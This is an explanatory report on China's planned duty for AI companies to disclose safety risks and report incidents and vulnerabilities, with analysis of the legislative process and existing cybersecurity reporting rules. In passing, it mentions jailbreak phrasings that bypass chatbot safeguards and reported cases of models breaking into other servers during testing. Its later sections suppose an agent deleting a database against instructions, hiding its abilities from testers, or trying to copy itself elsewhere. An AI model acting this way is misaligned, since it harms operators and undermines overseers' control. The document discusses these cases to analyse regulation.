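# China's planned duty on AI companies to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities

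## What did China's planning agency announce, and how does an AI law get made?

China plans to press companies that build or run artificial intelligence (AI) systems to disclose the dangers of those systems and to tell the authorities when something goes wrong. Wang Ruomeng, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's economic planning agency, announced this at a press briefing on 3 November 2026. The announcement is part of a broader programme for governing AI between 2026 and 2030, the years of China's 15th Five-Year Plan. The programme centres on a national AI law, which has been on the government's agenda since 2023, but no official draft is public.

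Five terms recur throughout this subject, and examples from cars help explain them. A safety risk is a possible source of harm that has not yet led to an event, such as worn brake pads. An incident is an event that caused harm or came close to it, such as when a car runs a red light and hits or narrowly misses a cyclist. Each law sets its own threshold for what counts as an incident. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit, such as a remote key whose signal a thief can copy. In an AI system, the weakness may be in ordinary software or in the model's own behaviour, for instance when a certain phrasing gets a chatbot to ignore its safeguards. Disclosure, in Chinese *pilu*, means making information known to users or the public, as when a carmaker posts a warning on its website. Reporting, *shangbao* or "report upward", means sending information to an authority, as when a carmaker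 files a defect notice with its regulator. The authority may keep that information confidential.

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", so an *anquan* incident could be a chatbot harming a user or a hacker breaking into a server. Wang addressed both developers (*kaifazhe*), the companies that build AI systems, and operators (*jingyingzhe*), the companies that run them as a business or service.

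### The briefing of 3 November 2026

The fullest account of the briefing is *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险* (Zhou, 2026), a report for the newspaper National Business Daily. The NDRC had opened a series of press conferences on the new five-year plan, with separate sessions on new sources of growth, the foundations of development, security, public well-being and the Belt and Road initiative. Wang spoke at the session on growth, where one of his colleagues forecast that the output of "emerging pillar industries" would double by 2030, to more than 10 trillion yuan. AI safety came up at this event about industrial policy in answer to a question about how China would balance development against security.

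Wang is a deputy director of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, ranking below the department's head and the commission's chairman and vice-chairmen. An official at this level can announce policy that his superiors have decided, but his statements cannot create a legal duty. His answer had four headings.

The first was rules, where Wang promised faster work on a "basic and comprehensive" AI law, further legislation on data, computing power and algorithms, and safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life of an AI system. Because the technology changes quickly, the government would also review the rules periodically and amend those that no longer fit.

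Most of the promises under the second heading, the regulatory environment, were to business. Companies would get transition periods before new requirements apply, clear enforcement standards, and advice meant to lower the cost of compliance. The NDRC would support "regulatory sandboxes", in which a company tries out a product under supervision and with some tolerance for error. There would be procedures for entering, testing in and leaving the sandboxes.

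Under the third heading, shared responsibility, Wang set out a task for each of four groups. Government departments are to coordinate better and recognise each other's inspection results, and industry associations are to agree on codes of self-discipline. Companies are to manage risk more consciously, and Wang spoke here of disclosing risks and reporting incidents and vulnerabilities. The public is to receive more education about AI.

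The last heading covered AI's effects on society. On employment, Wang spoke of recognising new occupations such as model trainer and data annotator, giving early warning where AI replaces workers, and adapting the social safety net to the change. He promised action against algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes and privacy leaks, special protection for children and the elderly, and measures against emotional dependence on chatbots.

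The disclosure remark appeared alongside voluntary codes and public education, separate from the passage on legislation. Another answer at the same briefing may partly explain what prompted it. According to East Money's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对 共研安全治理标准* (2026), Wang said several AI safety incidents had occurred worldwide that year, and a Chinese model had recently helped respond to an international emergency. He called on countries to cooperate on vulnerability notices, risk warnings and emergency response.

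### Who makes the rules

The NDRC steers economic policy. It does not pass statutes, but it drafts some of them. The State Council, China's cabinet, publishes a yearly legislative plan that assigns bills to ministries. Under the 2026 plan, translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), the NDRC is in charge of amending the law on bidding and tendering and shares the work on the price law. The NDRC also answers to the legislature for the economic plan. One of its deputy heads reported on that plan to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress in August 2026, on the State Council's behalf, according to Xinhua's *China striving to ensure good start to 15th Five-Year Plan period* (2026).

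Agencies other than the NDRC handle most day-to-day regulation of AI. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026) describes the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) as the principal regulator. The CAC led the drafting of most existing AI rules, runs the system under which companies file their algorithms with the state, and coordinates enforcement. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes the industry and helps write technical standards. The overview lists the NDRC only among the "other" authorities, as a supporter of AI infrastructure. The CAC or MIIT would therefore probably have to run any reporting duty, whichever body proposes it.

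The National People's Congress (NPC), China's national legislature, passes some statutes, but its Standing Committee, which meets throughout the year, passes far more. An ordinary bill starts in a ministry. The Ministry of Justice coordinates and plans the government's legislative work and drafts some bills itself. The State Council approves the text, and the Standing Committee then usually debates it three times before voting. Between 2021 and 2025, according to Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等* (2026), the State Council sent 60 bills to the Standing Committee. It also made or revised administrative regulations, which don't need a Standing Committee vote, 165 times.

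The instruments differ a good deal in force:

| Instrument | Who issues it | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | NPC or its Standing Committee | Binding; overrides everything below it | Cybersecurity Law |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Binding; must conform to statutes | Regulation on the Protection of Minors in Cyberspace |
| Ministry rule | A ministry or a body such as the CAC | Binding; may add duties only on the basis of a statute or an act of the State Council | Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) |
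| Standard | Standardisation Administration | Binding if mandatory (GB); otherwise recommended (GB/T) | GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content |
| Guideline or framework | Government bodies and expert committees | Not binding | AI Safety Governance Framework |

An instrument's title does not reliably show its legal rank. The "Measures" on internet information services, which the CAC, MIIT and the police ministry are revising, are an administrative regulation, while the "Interim Measures" on generative AI are a ministry rule. Formal rank also doesn't determine how much an instrument matters in practice. In April 2025 the Standardisation Administration issued three recommended standards on the security of generative AI. AI Safety in China (2025), a newsletter of the consultancy Concordia AI, found that companies have to treat these standards as requirements because they must submit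 documents that match them when registering their algorithms. The governance framework is a guideline with no legal force, but Legal 500 credits it with influencing later rules and standards. The government issued a third version in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

Most of China's AI-specific law consists of ministry rules. The main exception is an article added to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, which commits the state to support AI innovation and to strengthen risk prevention and oversight, but sets no detailed duties for companies. This is one reason lawyers want a statute. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences interviewed in Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), proposed moving the requirements on algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment from ministry rules to a higher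 legal rank in due course, to give them more authority. But he thought China should keep regulating field by field for now, and pass a unified AI law only once legislators understand the technology and its uses well enough to know what to regulate and how strictly.

### The AI law since 2023

The State Council's plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft AI law among the bills it was preparing for the Standing Committee. The 2025 plan omitted the draft law and referred only to advancing legislation for the "healthy development" of AI, and the Standing Committee's plan used similar wording. AI Safety in China described the change as an apparent step back, though perhaps more nuanced than it looked.

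Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, disputed that the state had lost interest. In a commentary translated in Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025), she argued that the broader wording allowed for several kinds of law: a general AI statute, laws on elements such as data, and amendments to laws for particular sectors. She added that entries in legislative plans come and go, and that the stamp tax law passed even though some annual plans had left it out. Zhang led one of the scholars' drafts of an AI law, so she had a stake in the optimistic reading. Her point about the plans is still sound, and it means that neither a listing nor an omission is strong evidence of whether a law will pass.

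Officials took up the subject again in 2026. On 9 March, the Standing Committee pledged in its annual work report to strengthen research on AI legislation, as Global Times (2026) reported. Three days later the justice minister, He Rong, promised to accelerate that research, according to Xinhua's *Minister* (2026), but neither statement mentioned a bill.

The State Council and the Standing Committee both published their plans for the year on 11 May. The State Council used the stronger language, promising to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI, but that promise is in the preface. Its plan lists 14 bills for submission and another 28 in preparation, and none of them is an AI law. The State Council names drafting bodies only for listed projects, so it is also unclear who will write the AI law. Formally, the law had a firmer place in 2023, when it was at least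 on the preparatory list.

The legislature's plan is even more cautious. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) lists 15 bills for continued review and 19 for a first reading. AI is in a third group, of preparatory projects, which the departments concerned are to research and draft promptly and the committee will schedule for review "as circumstances allow". The plan names more than twenty specific laws to make or amend in this group, from a telecommunications law to a revised railway law, but it lists AI at the end as an area for "legislative projects", which could mean one law or several.

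On 31 July the NDRC itself went further. Its spokesman, Jiang Yi, said that China would speed up the legislative process for the "AI Law", using the name of a single statute. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* quotes him as hoping for a model of AI governance with Chinese characteristics. ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reported that at the same briefing he called for a system of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Such a system would need information from companies, so Jiang's remarks pointed towards what Wang said about reporting three months later. The NDRC has twice spoken publicly about the law, which may mean that it is involved in drafting it, but neither of the plans published in May confirms this.

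Wang's passage on legislation follows the State Council's May agenda almost phrase by phrase. Both begin by promising to accelerate comprehensive legislation, then turn to laws for the "common elements" of AI, naming data, computing power and algorithms in that order, and then to rules for important uses of AI. Wang left property rights, cybersecurity and supply-chain security out of the list of elements, and he called the planned legislation "basic" where the agenda had linked it to healthy development. His additions included life-cycle safety standards and periodic review of the rules. On the AI law, the November briefing therefore restated a six-month-old cabinet commitment. The May passage on AI has no counterpart to the remark about disclosure.

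Work on the narrower laws and policies has meanwhile produced at least one text, the draft opinions on data rules for AI that the National Data Administration published for comment on 26 November. The draft is a policy document and not part of the AI law. Its twelve measures, summarised in Legal Daily's *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展* (2026), cover matters such as property rights in data, the use of data in training, and responsibility when data is transferred.

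As far as is known in early December 2026, the Chinese authorities have published neither an official draft of the law nor a timetable for it. Legal 500 noted earlier in the year that no official draft had been released, and on 4 November Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China still had no dedicated national AI law. The texts in circulation are scholars' proposals and have no official standing. A bill could still appear without much warning, because the Standing Committee's plan allows the committee to take up laws not listed in the plan if they are needed for purposes such as national security or the development of new "productive forces". Chinese officials regularly apply that phrase to AI. The bill would then normally go through three readings, at sessions usually held every two months.

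## What exactly would companies have to disclose, and is it a legal duty yet?

As of early December 2026, disclosure is not yet a legal duty of the kind Wang described, because no published law, regulation or ministry rule contains it. Older reporting duties, mainly in cybersecurity law, still apply. All that is known about the new duty comes from one sentence in Wang's answer on 3 November, and some accounts of the briefing make the duty sound stricter and more public than Wang's wording did.

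### The wording

National Business Daily, whose reporter attended the briefing, printed Wang's sentence in Chinese. He said that the state would *tuidong* ("push" or "promote") developers and operators to become more conscious of managing risk, promptly disclose (*pilu*) safety risks, and proactively report upward (*shangbao*) safety incidents and information about vulnerabilities. The Chinese sentence has no grammatical subject, which is common in official speech, so "the state" is an interpretation. A few sentences earlier, Wang had named the NDRC as the body that would support regulatory sandboxes, but he did not say which body would push companies to disclose and report.

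The newspaper's text is probably close to what Wang said. Caixin separately quoted his passage on legislation, and the two versions match almost word for word, including a metaphor about the beams and pillars of a house. But neither Caixin nor Xinhua quoted the sentence on disclosure, so its wording can't be checked against their reports. The NDRC's notice of the briefing, reposted by the finance site CNFOL, refers to an official transcript, which would take precedence over the newspaper's text if the two differed.

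A different version appeared the same afternoon in Phoenix's *美媒：中国正在给狂奔的人工智能装上“安全阀”* (2026), an article by a Chinese media group that cites Bloomberg.

| | Wang's words in National Business Daily | The version in Phoenix |
|---|---|---|
| Force | The state "will push" companies (*jiang tuidong*) | Companies "need to" (*xu*) |
| Safety risks | Promptly disclose | Proactively disclose |
| Incidents | Proactively report upward | Proactively disclose |
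| Vulnerabilities | Proactively report upward | Proactively disclose |

The Phoenix version was probably translated into English and back into Chinese. It uses a different Chinese word for "operators", and its quotations differ from the Chinese reports of the same remarks. According to a report on the news portal Sina, Wang spoke of vulnerability *tongbao*, or notification, in his answer on international cooperation, but this too became "disclosure" in Phoenix. An English summary saying that companies "must disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities" would make the same two errors, turning a plan to push companies into an obligation and merging two verbs that imply different audiences.

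Suppose a company finds that its medical chatbot sometimes recommends dangerous doses. On the natural reading of *pilu*, the company should disclose this safety risk to its users or the public. If a patient then takes such a dose and falls ill, that is an incident, and Wang spoke only of reporting incidents to the authorities. He did not say that other patients would be told. A system built on his words could therefore give the public general warnings while the record of actual harm stayed with the authorities.

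The categories also overlap. A phrase that gets a chatbot to ignore its safeguards is both a vulnerability and a safety risk. Publishing the phrase would warn users but also help attackers. A law could require companies to describe the danger publicly and send the technical details only to an authority, but Wang did not say which information he would make public.

"Push" is weaker than "must" because it describes what the state will do and leaves open whether it will use orders, incentives or persuasion. Chinese statutes normally impose duties with *yingdang*, usually translated as "shall", and a company that fails to meet such a duty has broken the law. The first thing Wang wanted companies to improve was their awareness of risk, which a law can hardly command directly.

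Wang did not say that the AI law would contain a disclosure duty. It may well do so, but that is also an inference, because the sentence was separate from his remarks on the law.

### What Wang left open

Wang named developers and operators but set no minimum size, number of users or level of computing power. It is unclear whether a bank that adapts another company's model for its customers would count as an operator, a developer or both. When a system causes harm, the developer and the operator may each hold only part of the relevant information, and a law would have to specify which of them must report. Zhi Zhenfeng, the legal scholar interviewed by Legal Daily, wanted legislation to separate the liability of developers, providers and users, a different division from Wang's. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an online news summary, named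 DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba as companies likely to fall under the planned rules but gave no full list.

Wang did not define an incident either. In his answer on international cooperation, he used the term for events around the world in 2026 but did not name them. Phoenix linked the planned rules to two cases in which AI models broke into other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI disclosed that, during testing, one of its models had broken into servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic found three intrusions by its Claude models when it reviewed more than 141,000 evaluations. If Chinese regulators have such cases in mind, the duty would need to cover models under test as well as products on sale. It is also unclear whether psychological harm to a user would count as an incident, because Wang discussed emotional dependence on chatbots under another heading.

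The sentence contains no reporting deadline. Companies would disclose risks "promptly" but report incidents and vulnerabilities only "proactively", which suggests that they should come forward before anyone asks. A deadline would also need a starting point, because a company may notice strange behaviour on Monday, confirm the cause on Thursday and learn a month later that someone was hurt.

"Upward" implies that companies would report to an authority, but Wang did not name one. He promised better coordination among government departments, which could lead to a single reporting channel, though he did not mention one. He also did not say whether the authority would publish the reports, share them with other companies or keep them confidential.

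There was no mention of penalties, or of protection for those who report. An incident report can be used as evidence against the company that files it, so without penalties for staying silent or leniency for reporting, a company may find it commercially safer to say nothing. Employees and outside researchers who report a problem also face risks, such as dismissal or a lawsuit. Wang promised more tolerance for error, but only in connection with regulatory sandboxes.

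A disclosure duty would also be difficult to apply to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, alter and run. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight. Phoenix cited research by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face that found Chinese models made up 17.1 per cent of worldwide open-model downloads over a year, compared with 15.8 per cent for American models. Phoenix also reported that developers had built more than 170,000 derivative models on Alibaba's Qwen series. Alibaba can't observe what most of those derivatives do, so it couldn't meet a duty to report every incident involving them. But a duty limited to the developer's own service would miss much of the use.

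The position of foreign companies is equally uncertain, because Wang did not say how far the rules would reach. His words would fit both a Chinese operator running a model built abroad and a Chinese company's chatbot harming someone in Brazil.

### How the promised relief could soften a duty

Under his first two headings, Wang made several promises to business that would affect a reporting duty if one became law, most directly the promise of transition periods. He did not say how long these would be. If a law took effect in January but gave companies a year to prepare, a company whose system caused harm in June might not have to report it. Companies do need time, though, to set up monitoring and choose who decides whether to report an incident.

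Compliance guidance could weaken or strengthen the duty to disclose. Wang wanted officials to advise companies sector by sector and to develop assessment, consulting and certification services. Guidance for hospitals might explain which chatbot errors count as incidents, and exclude many minor ones. But clear guidance also makes it harder for a company to plead ignorance, and it could become a requirement in practice, as China's recommended standards on generative AI have done.

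The sandboxes could create exceptions. National Business Daily reported that Wang wanted plans for absorbing risks to be in place beforehand. A regulator supervising a sandbox might learn of failures sooner than it would outside one, and might also agree not to punish them. It is unclear whether those failures would still go into a national system of incident reports, which matters because companies are likely to bring their newest and least understood products to the sandboxes.

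Periodic review would let officials adjust the rules over time. They could raise the reporting threshold if companies sent the authority too many trivial reports, or lower it after a serious accident. Wang did not say who would carry out the reviews or how often.

The government could still intend a strong duty despite these promises, since legislators often combine new obligations with time to adapt. Chinese legal scholars have recommended much the same mixture for the AI law. Dai Xin, a vice-dean of Peking University's law school, told Legal Daily that the law should set a safety floor and leave industry moderate room for trial and error above it. Dai also thought the law should focus on a general framework for who decides what and by which procedures. Such a law might contain a single article on incident reporting and leave the threshold and deadline to later ministry rules. Companies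 might then not learn exactly what they had to report until well after the law passed.

### Forecast of law or exhortation?

There are good reasons to expect legislation. Wang presented his third heading as clarifying responsibilities, which is usually done by law. ITHome reported that the NDRC's spokesman called in July for a warning system, which would work badly if companies could withhold what they knew. Phoenix also noted that the outline of the five-year plan calls for exploring "trigger-based" supervision, in which regulators largely leave a business alone until a defined event prompts them to step in, so someone has to tell them about the event.

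The verb "push" (*tuidong*) could mean either a binding or a voluntary measure. Wang used it several times in the same answer. He would "push" for new occupations to enter the national classification, which requires a formal government decision, and he wanted industry associations to "push" for codes of self-discipline, which are voluntary.

The case that Wang was urging companies to disclose, rather than announcing a legal duty, rests more on the context than on the sentence itself. Elsewhere he spoke explicitly of legislation, and of a resolute crackdown on crimes committed with AI. His language on disclosure was milder, and he placed it between industry codes and public education. Xinhua's report mentioned the mutual recognition of inspection results, a technical point under the same heading, but not disclosure. If its reporters had understood the remark as news of a coming legal duty,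 they would probably have included it, though a short summary of a long briefing is weak evidence of what officials intend.

The NDRC could also use its influence over money and projects to require disclosure from some companies, which would go further than an appeal to good conduct but would not need a statute. One of Wang's colleagues said at the briefing that the commission had worked with other departments to launch 136 flagship projects for putting new technologies to use. It could make incident reporting a condition of joining such projects, which would bind the companies that wanted to take part without creating a general duty. *这5场发布会，传递了哪些信号* (Li, 2026), a summary of the whole series of briefings in the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, reported that the five-year plan was turning into specialised plans, implementation schemes and lists of projects, none of which is a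 statute.

Judging by the wording alone, officials are probably urging companies to disclose rather than requiring them to. The wider plans make some binding duty likely later, and a duty to report incidents to an authority seems more likely than a duty to disclose risks publicly. Officials need incident reports for the warning system they have announced, and Chinese companies already send similar reports under cybersecurity law. With public disclosure, companies would have to publicize the weaknesses of their own products, and the officials' stated plans depend on it much less.

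## What must AI companies in China already report when something goes wrong?

AI companies in China must already report large data leaks, serious outages and unlawful content to the authorities. They usually have four hours to report a large leak. Most of these duties come from laws on computer networks and data, which apply to a chatbot much as they apply to an online shop. A few rules are specific to AI services, but they mainly concern the output users see.

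### The national rules on cybersecurity incidents

The most detailed duties are in the CAC's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, a ministry rule in force since 1 November 2025. The measures bind "network operators", meaning anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one. This includes a company that offers a chatbot to users in China and a bank that runs one for its customers. According to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025), the measures create no new substantive duties. The Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law already required companies to report, and the CAC standardised the procedure, deadlines and contents of the reports.

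The CAC's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025), a set of official answers about the measures, defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that harms a network, an information system, or the data and business applications in it, and that has a negative effect on the state, society or the economy. The cause can be an attack, human error, a software or hardware defect, or a natural disaster. A chatbot failure could therefore count whether a faulty update or hackers caused it.

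An operator that learns of an incident must first grade it on a four-level scale. The lowest level, "ordinary", covers any incident that doesn't meet a threshold for the other three. Meeting any one threshold is enough to put an incident in a higher level. Yang (2025) lists the thresholds in *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, and the ones below matter most to companies.

| | Relatively major | Major | Particularly major |
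|---|---|---|---|
| People whose personal information leaks | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| Direct economic loss | 5 million yuan | 20 million yuan | 100 million yuan |
| Critical infrastructure completely down | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Main function of critical infrastructure down | 30 minutes | 3 hours | 24 hours |
| People whose transport or utilities suffer | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |

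Summaries of the annex conflict on one line. *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a guide from Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO, gives 30 minutes and two hours for "relatively major" outages of critical infrastructure.

An incident's severity rating can depend on the kind of data leaked as well as the number of people affected. "Important data" is an official category for data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public health. Mayer Brown reads the measures as rating any leak of such data at least "relatively major", however few people it affects. In the summaries by Yang and JETRO, the leak must also threaten national security and social stability to get that rating.

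It is less clear whether companies must report ordinary incidents. JETRO reads the measures as exempting them. The translation in China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* requires reports only at the three higher levels, which supports this reading. Yang found no explicit exemption and suggested that cautious companies might report ordinary incidents anyway. The exemption is the more natural reading, but other laws and sector rules can still require a report.

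The deadline depends on whose system the incident affects. Most companies must report to the provincial office of the CAC within four hours. Operators of critical information infrastructure have one hour to tell their sector's regulator and the police. Such infrastructure consists of systems in fields such as energy, finance and transport whose failure could gravely harm the country. Central government bodies have two hours. When the incident is major or worse, the authority that receives the report must pass it to the national level within 30 minutes or an hour, depending on the channel. JETRO presents these relay times as deadlines for companies, but according to the CAC's answers, they apply to the authorities.

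It is also unclear when the four hours start. In China Law Library's translation, an operator must grade an incident "upon becoming aware" of it, which suggests that they start at discovery. Yang's translation of the official form refers to four hours from the incident itself. The difference matters for leaks, which companies may discover weeks after they begin.

Companies rarely know much within four hours, so the measures require the first report to include only the organisation's name, basic facts about the affected system, the time and place, the type and level of the incident, the harm so far, and the company's response and its effect. After a ransomware attack, the report must also include the ransom demand. The probable cause, the likely course of events, clues about an attacker and requests for help can follow within 72 hours of the first report, according to the form, although China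 Law Library gives the limit as 24 hours. Within 30 days of dealing with the incident, the company must send a final report on its causes, the harm, who was responsible, the repairs and the lessons.

The measures also reach suppliers indirectly. An operator must require the firms that provide its security, system operation or maintenance to report incidents to it promptly and help it file its report. A hospital that rents a chatbot from an AI company could use such a contract clause to learn of a breach at that company, but it is uncertain whether supplying a model counts as one of these services.

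### Penalties and leniency

The measures set no fines and refer to other laws for penalties. Article 27 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators to have an emergency plan and to report incidents as the rules prescribe. Under the 2017 text, an ordinary operator that neglected this duty could be fined only if it refused to correct the problem or if harm followed, and the maximum was 100,000 yuan. According to JETRO, the authorities can now impose a fine for the breach alone. In the gravest cases, the maximum is 10 million yuan for a company and 1 million for a responsible individual.

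Penalties for mishandling personal information can be higher still. Yang notes that the Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's revenue for serious breaches. Authorities can also suspend the business and bar the people responsible from certain posts.

A company that reports an incident late, incompletely or falsely, or conceals it, faces a heavier penalty if serious harm results. One that had reasonable protection in place, followed its emergency plan, reduced the harm and reported on time may get a lighter penalty or none. This partly addresses the worry that a report will be used as evidence against the company that files it. But the leniency is discretionary, so a company deciding whether to report can't count on it.

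### Duties in other laws

The Cybersecurity Law's new article on AI, Article 20, adds no reporting duty. A company that breaks the incident rules therefore violates Article 27, whether or not its product uses AI.

Several other rules do oblige AI companies to tell someone when things go wrong:

| Rule | Trigger | Who must act | Whom they must tell | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 57 | An actual or possible leak, alteration or loss of personal information | The organisation handling the information | The authorities and the people affected | No number of hours |
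| Network Data Security Management Regulations | A data security incident | The organisation handling the data | The authorities, and those whose interests it harms | As other rules prescribe |
| The same regulations | A defect or other risk in a product or service that endangers national security or the public interest | The provider | The authorities | 24 hours |
| Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Unlawful output, or a user's illegal use of the service | The service provider | The authorities | No number of hours |
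| Rules on human-like AI companions (2026) | A user at serious risk, for instance of suicide | The service provider | A guardian or emergency contact | No number of hours |

The Network Data Security Management Regulations, which have applied since 1 January 2025, are State Council administrative regulations, so they rank above the CAC's measures. Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* describes the CAC's measures as apparently more limited in application than the regulations' reporting requirements. One reason is that the regulations' 24-hour duty starts when there is a risk, even if no harm has occurred. The regulations also require generative AI providers to manage the security of their training data and to prevent and deal with data risks. Violations lead to penalties under the regulations or under the cybersecurity and data statutes.

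The 2023 measures on generative AI deal with content. The CAC issued them with several other bodies, including the NDRC (Chen 2023, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》的五大要点解读*). A provider that finds its model has produced unlawful content must stop the output, remove the content, correct the model (for instance by further training) and report to the authorities. It must also report anyone who uses the service for illegal activities. Chinese law bans a wide range of content, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, pornography and false information that disrupts the economy. A provider that fails to act faces penalties under existing statutes.

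These measures have no severity levels, so as written they require a report for even one unlawful answer. They cover only services for the public. Legal 500 notes that they exclude research and development that the public cannot access, so they don't require a report when a model produces the same text in a laboratory.

The rules on AI companions, in force since 15 July 2026, apply to services that offer continuous emotional interaction, but not to tools such as tutoring bots. An earlier draft would have required a human to take over a conversation when a user spoke of suicide. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the final text requires companies to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. This could save a user's life, but it does not give regulators a record of how often such crises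 occur.

The companion rules do give regulators information through safety assessments. Legal 500 reports that a provider must submit one to the provincial CAC office after a major technical change, or when its service reaches a threshold such as one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The CAC learns from these assessments how providers of large services plan to manage their risks. It also hears from the public through a platform for complaints about AI, which it opened in June 2026.

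### The emergency guide for generative AI

China's closest equivalent to an incident system for AI itself is a guide that is not legally binding. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, adopted this emergency response guide for generative AI services on 15 September 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes it as the country's first attempt at a structured plan for generative AI emergencies.

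The guide takes its ten categories of incident from GB/T 20986-2023, a general national standard on cybersecurity. AI Safety in China describes the three that matter most for AI services. Content incidents involve harmful or illegal output, and the guide's examples include a model that shares hacking techniques. Data incidents include leaks and "poisoning", in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from. Cyberattacks include tampering with the model and flooding a service with traffic until it stops working.

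A provider then grades the incident by the importance of the service and data, the loss to the business and the harm to society. Level 1, the most serious, includes AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security. Level 2 includes a mass leak of sensitive personal data. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* reports that incidents at levels 1 to 3 call for immediate reporting, while level 4 incidents go through routine reporting.

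The rest of the guide covers what companies should do before, during and after an emergency. They should form a response team, hold drills, and monitor the model's inputs and outputs with automatic alerts. When something goes wrong, they may have to suspend the service or retrain the model, and afterwards they should review the incident and update their plans. Much of this follows ordinary cybersecurity practice, with additions for the ways a model can fail.

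TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft from the same series, describes such guides as technical documents that provide guidance on standards. A company that ignores the reporting steps in the emergency guide has therefore broken no law unless another rule also requires the report. But regulators could still use the guide to judge whether a company's emergency plan was adequate, much as they already expect companies to meet the recommended standards on generative AI.

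China is also promoting similar guidance abroad. MIIT co-submitted the *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI Guidelines for security incident management* (2026), a draft on generative AI services at the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

### A leak affecting 1.2 million users

Suppose a fault in a Chinese chatbot service lets strangers read other people's conversations, along with their names and telephone numbers. The service isn't critical infrastructure. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 June, staff discover the leak and find that it affects 1.2 million people. The incident is "relatively major" because it affects more than one million but fewer than ten million people.

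| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 June, 1 p.m. | First report to the provincial CAC office |
| Tuesday 2 June, 9 a.m. | Report to the local police, if someone broke into the system |
| Thursday 4 June, 1 p.m. | Further details, if the company filed its first report at 1 p.m. on Monday without them |
| Friday 10 July | Final report, if the company finishes dealing with the leak on 10 June |

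The police deadline comes from an older regulation on computer systems. Li, Huang and Zhao (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, cite it alongside the CAC's measures in *数据安全事件频发，企业如何防御？（下）*. They consider one million leaked records and a loss of 5 million yuan the two thresholds that companies cross most easily. However, the first threshold in the measures is based on the number of people affected, not the number of records. If the 1.2 million records were conversations belonging to 300,000 users, the leak would stay below the first threshold, though it could still cross the second.

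With 12 million people affected, the incident would be "major". The company would still have four hours to report it, but the provincial office would then have one hour to alert the national CAC. A bank running the same chatbot might have only one hour, because financial regulators set shorter deadlines.

A leak affecting 900,000 people would normally be "ordinary" and fall outside the four-hour rule. The company would still have to notify the data protection authorities, because Article 57 of the Personal Information Protection Law has no minimum number of victims. Much of the difference between this leak and one affecting 1.2 million people is therefore how fast the company must report and how much it must submit.

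The company must also decide what to tell its users. By law, it may stay silent if its measures have effectively prevented harm, although the authorities can still order it to notify people. Li and colleagues call this one of the hardest decisions in handling a leak. Notifying users may cause a public outcry, but staying silent may bring a heavier penalty if the authorities later conclude that the danger remained. Enforcement is a real risk. The Shanghai office of the CAC put leaks caused by neglected security duties first among its model cases for 2025 and penalised all the companies involved.

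### When a model misbehaves without causing damage

The national measures could already cover some cases of an AI system acting against its developer's wishes. For example, a coding agent, a model that carries out programming tasks by itself, might delete a customer database despite instructions to leave it alone. If the direct loss were 6 million yuan, the operator would have to report it within four hours. The definition of an incident includes software defects and "other" causes, so this duty would apply whether the agent misunderstood its instructions or disregarded them.

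Now suppose the agent tries to delete the database but an access control stops it. Under the CAC's definition, this is not an incident because the network, the data and the business are unharmed, even though the developer has learned something important about the model. The annex's catch-all category for "other" threats at each level helps to grade incidents but doesn't remove the requirement of harm. The same reasoning would exclude a model that hides its abilities from testers, or one that tries and fails to copy itself to another server.

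The version of the reporting form that JETRO reproduces has boxes for latent security risks and abnormal incidents, and a company could tick either to describe a misbehaving model. Such a report would be voluntary, because the measures don't require it and the form can't add a duty to them.

The rules about risks provide a better argument for a duty to report. Under the Cybersecurity Law, a provider that discovers "security defects, vulnerabilities or other risks" in its product or service must fix them at once, inform users and report to the authorities. Separate rules govern how companies handle vulnerabilities in network products. A regulator could treat an agent's tendency to evade controls as a security defect. If that defect endangered national security or the public interest, the 24-hour reporting duty in the Network Data Security Management Regulations would apply.

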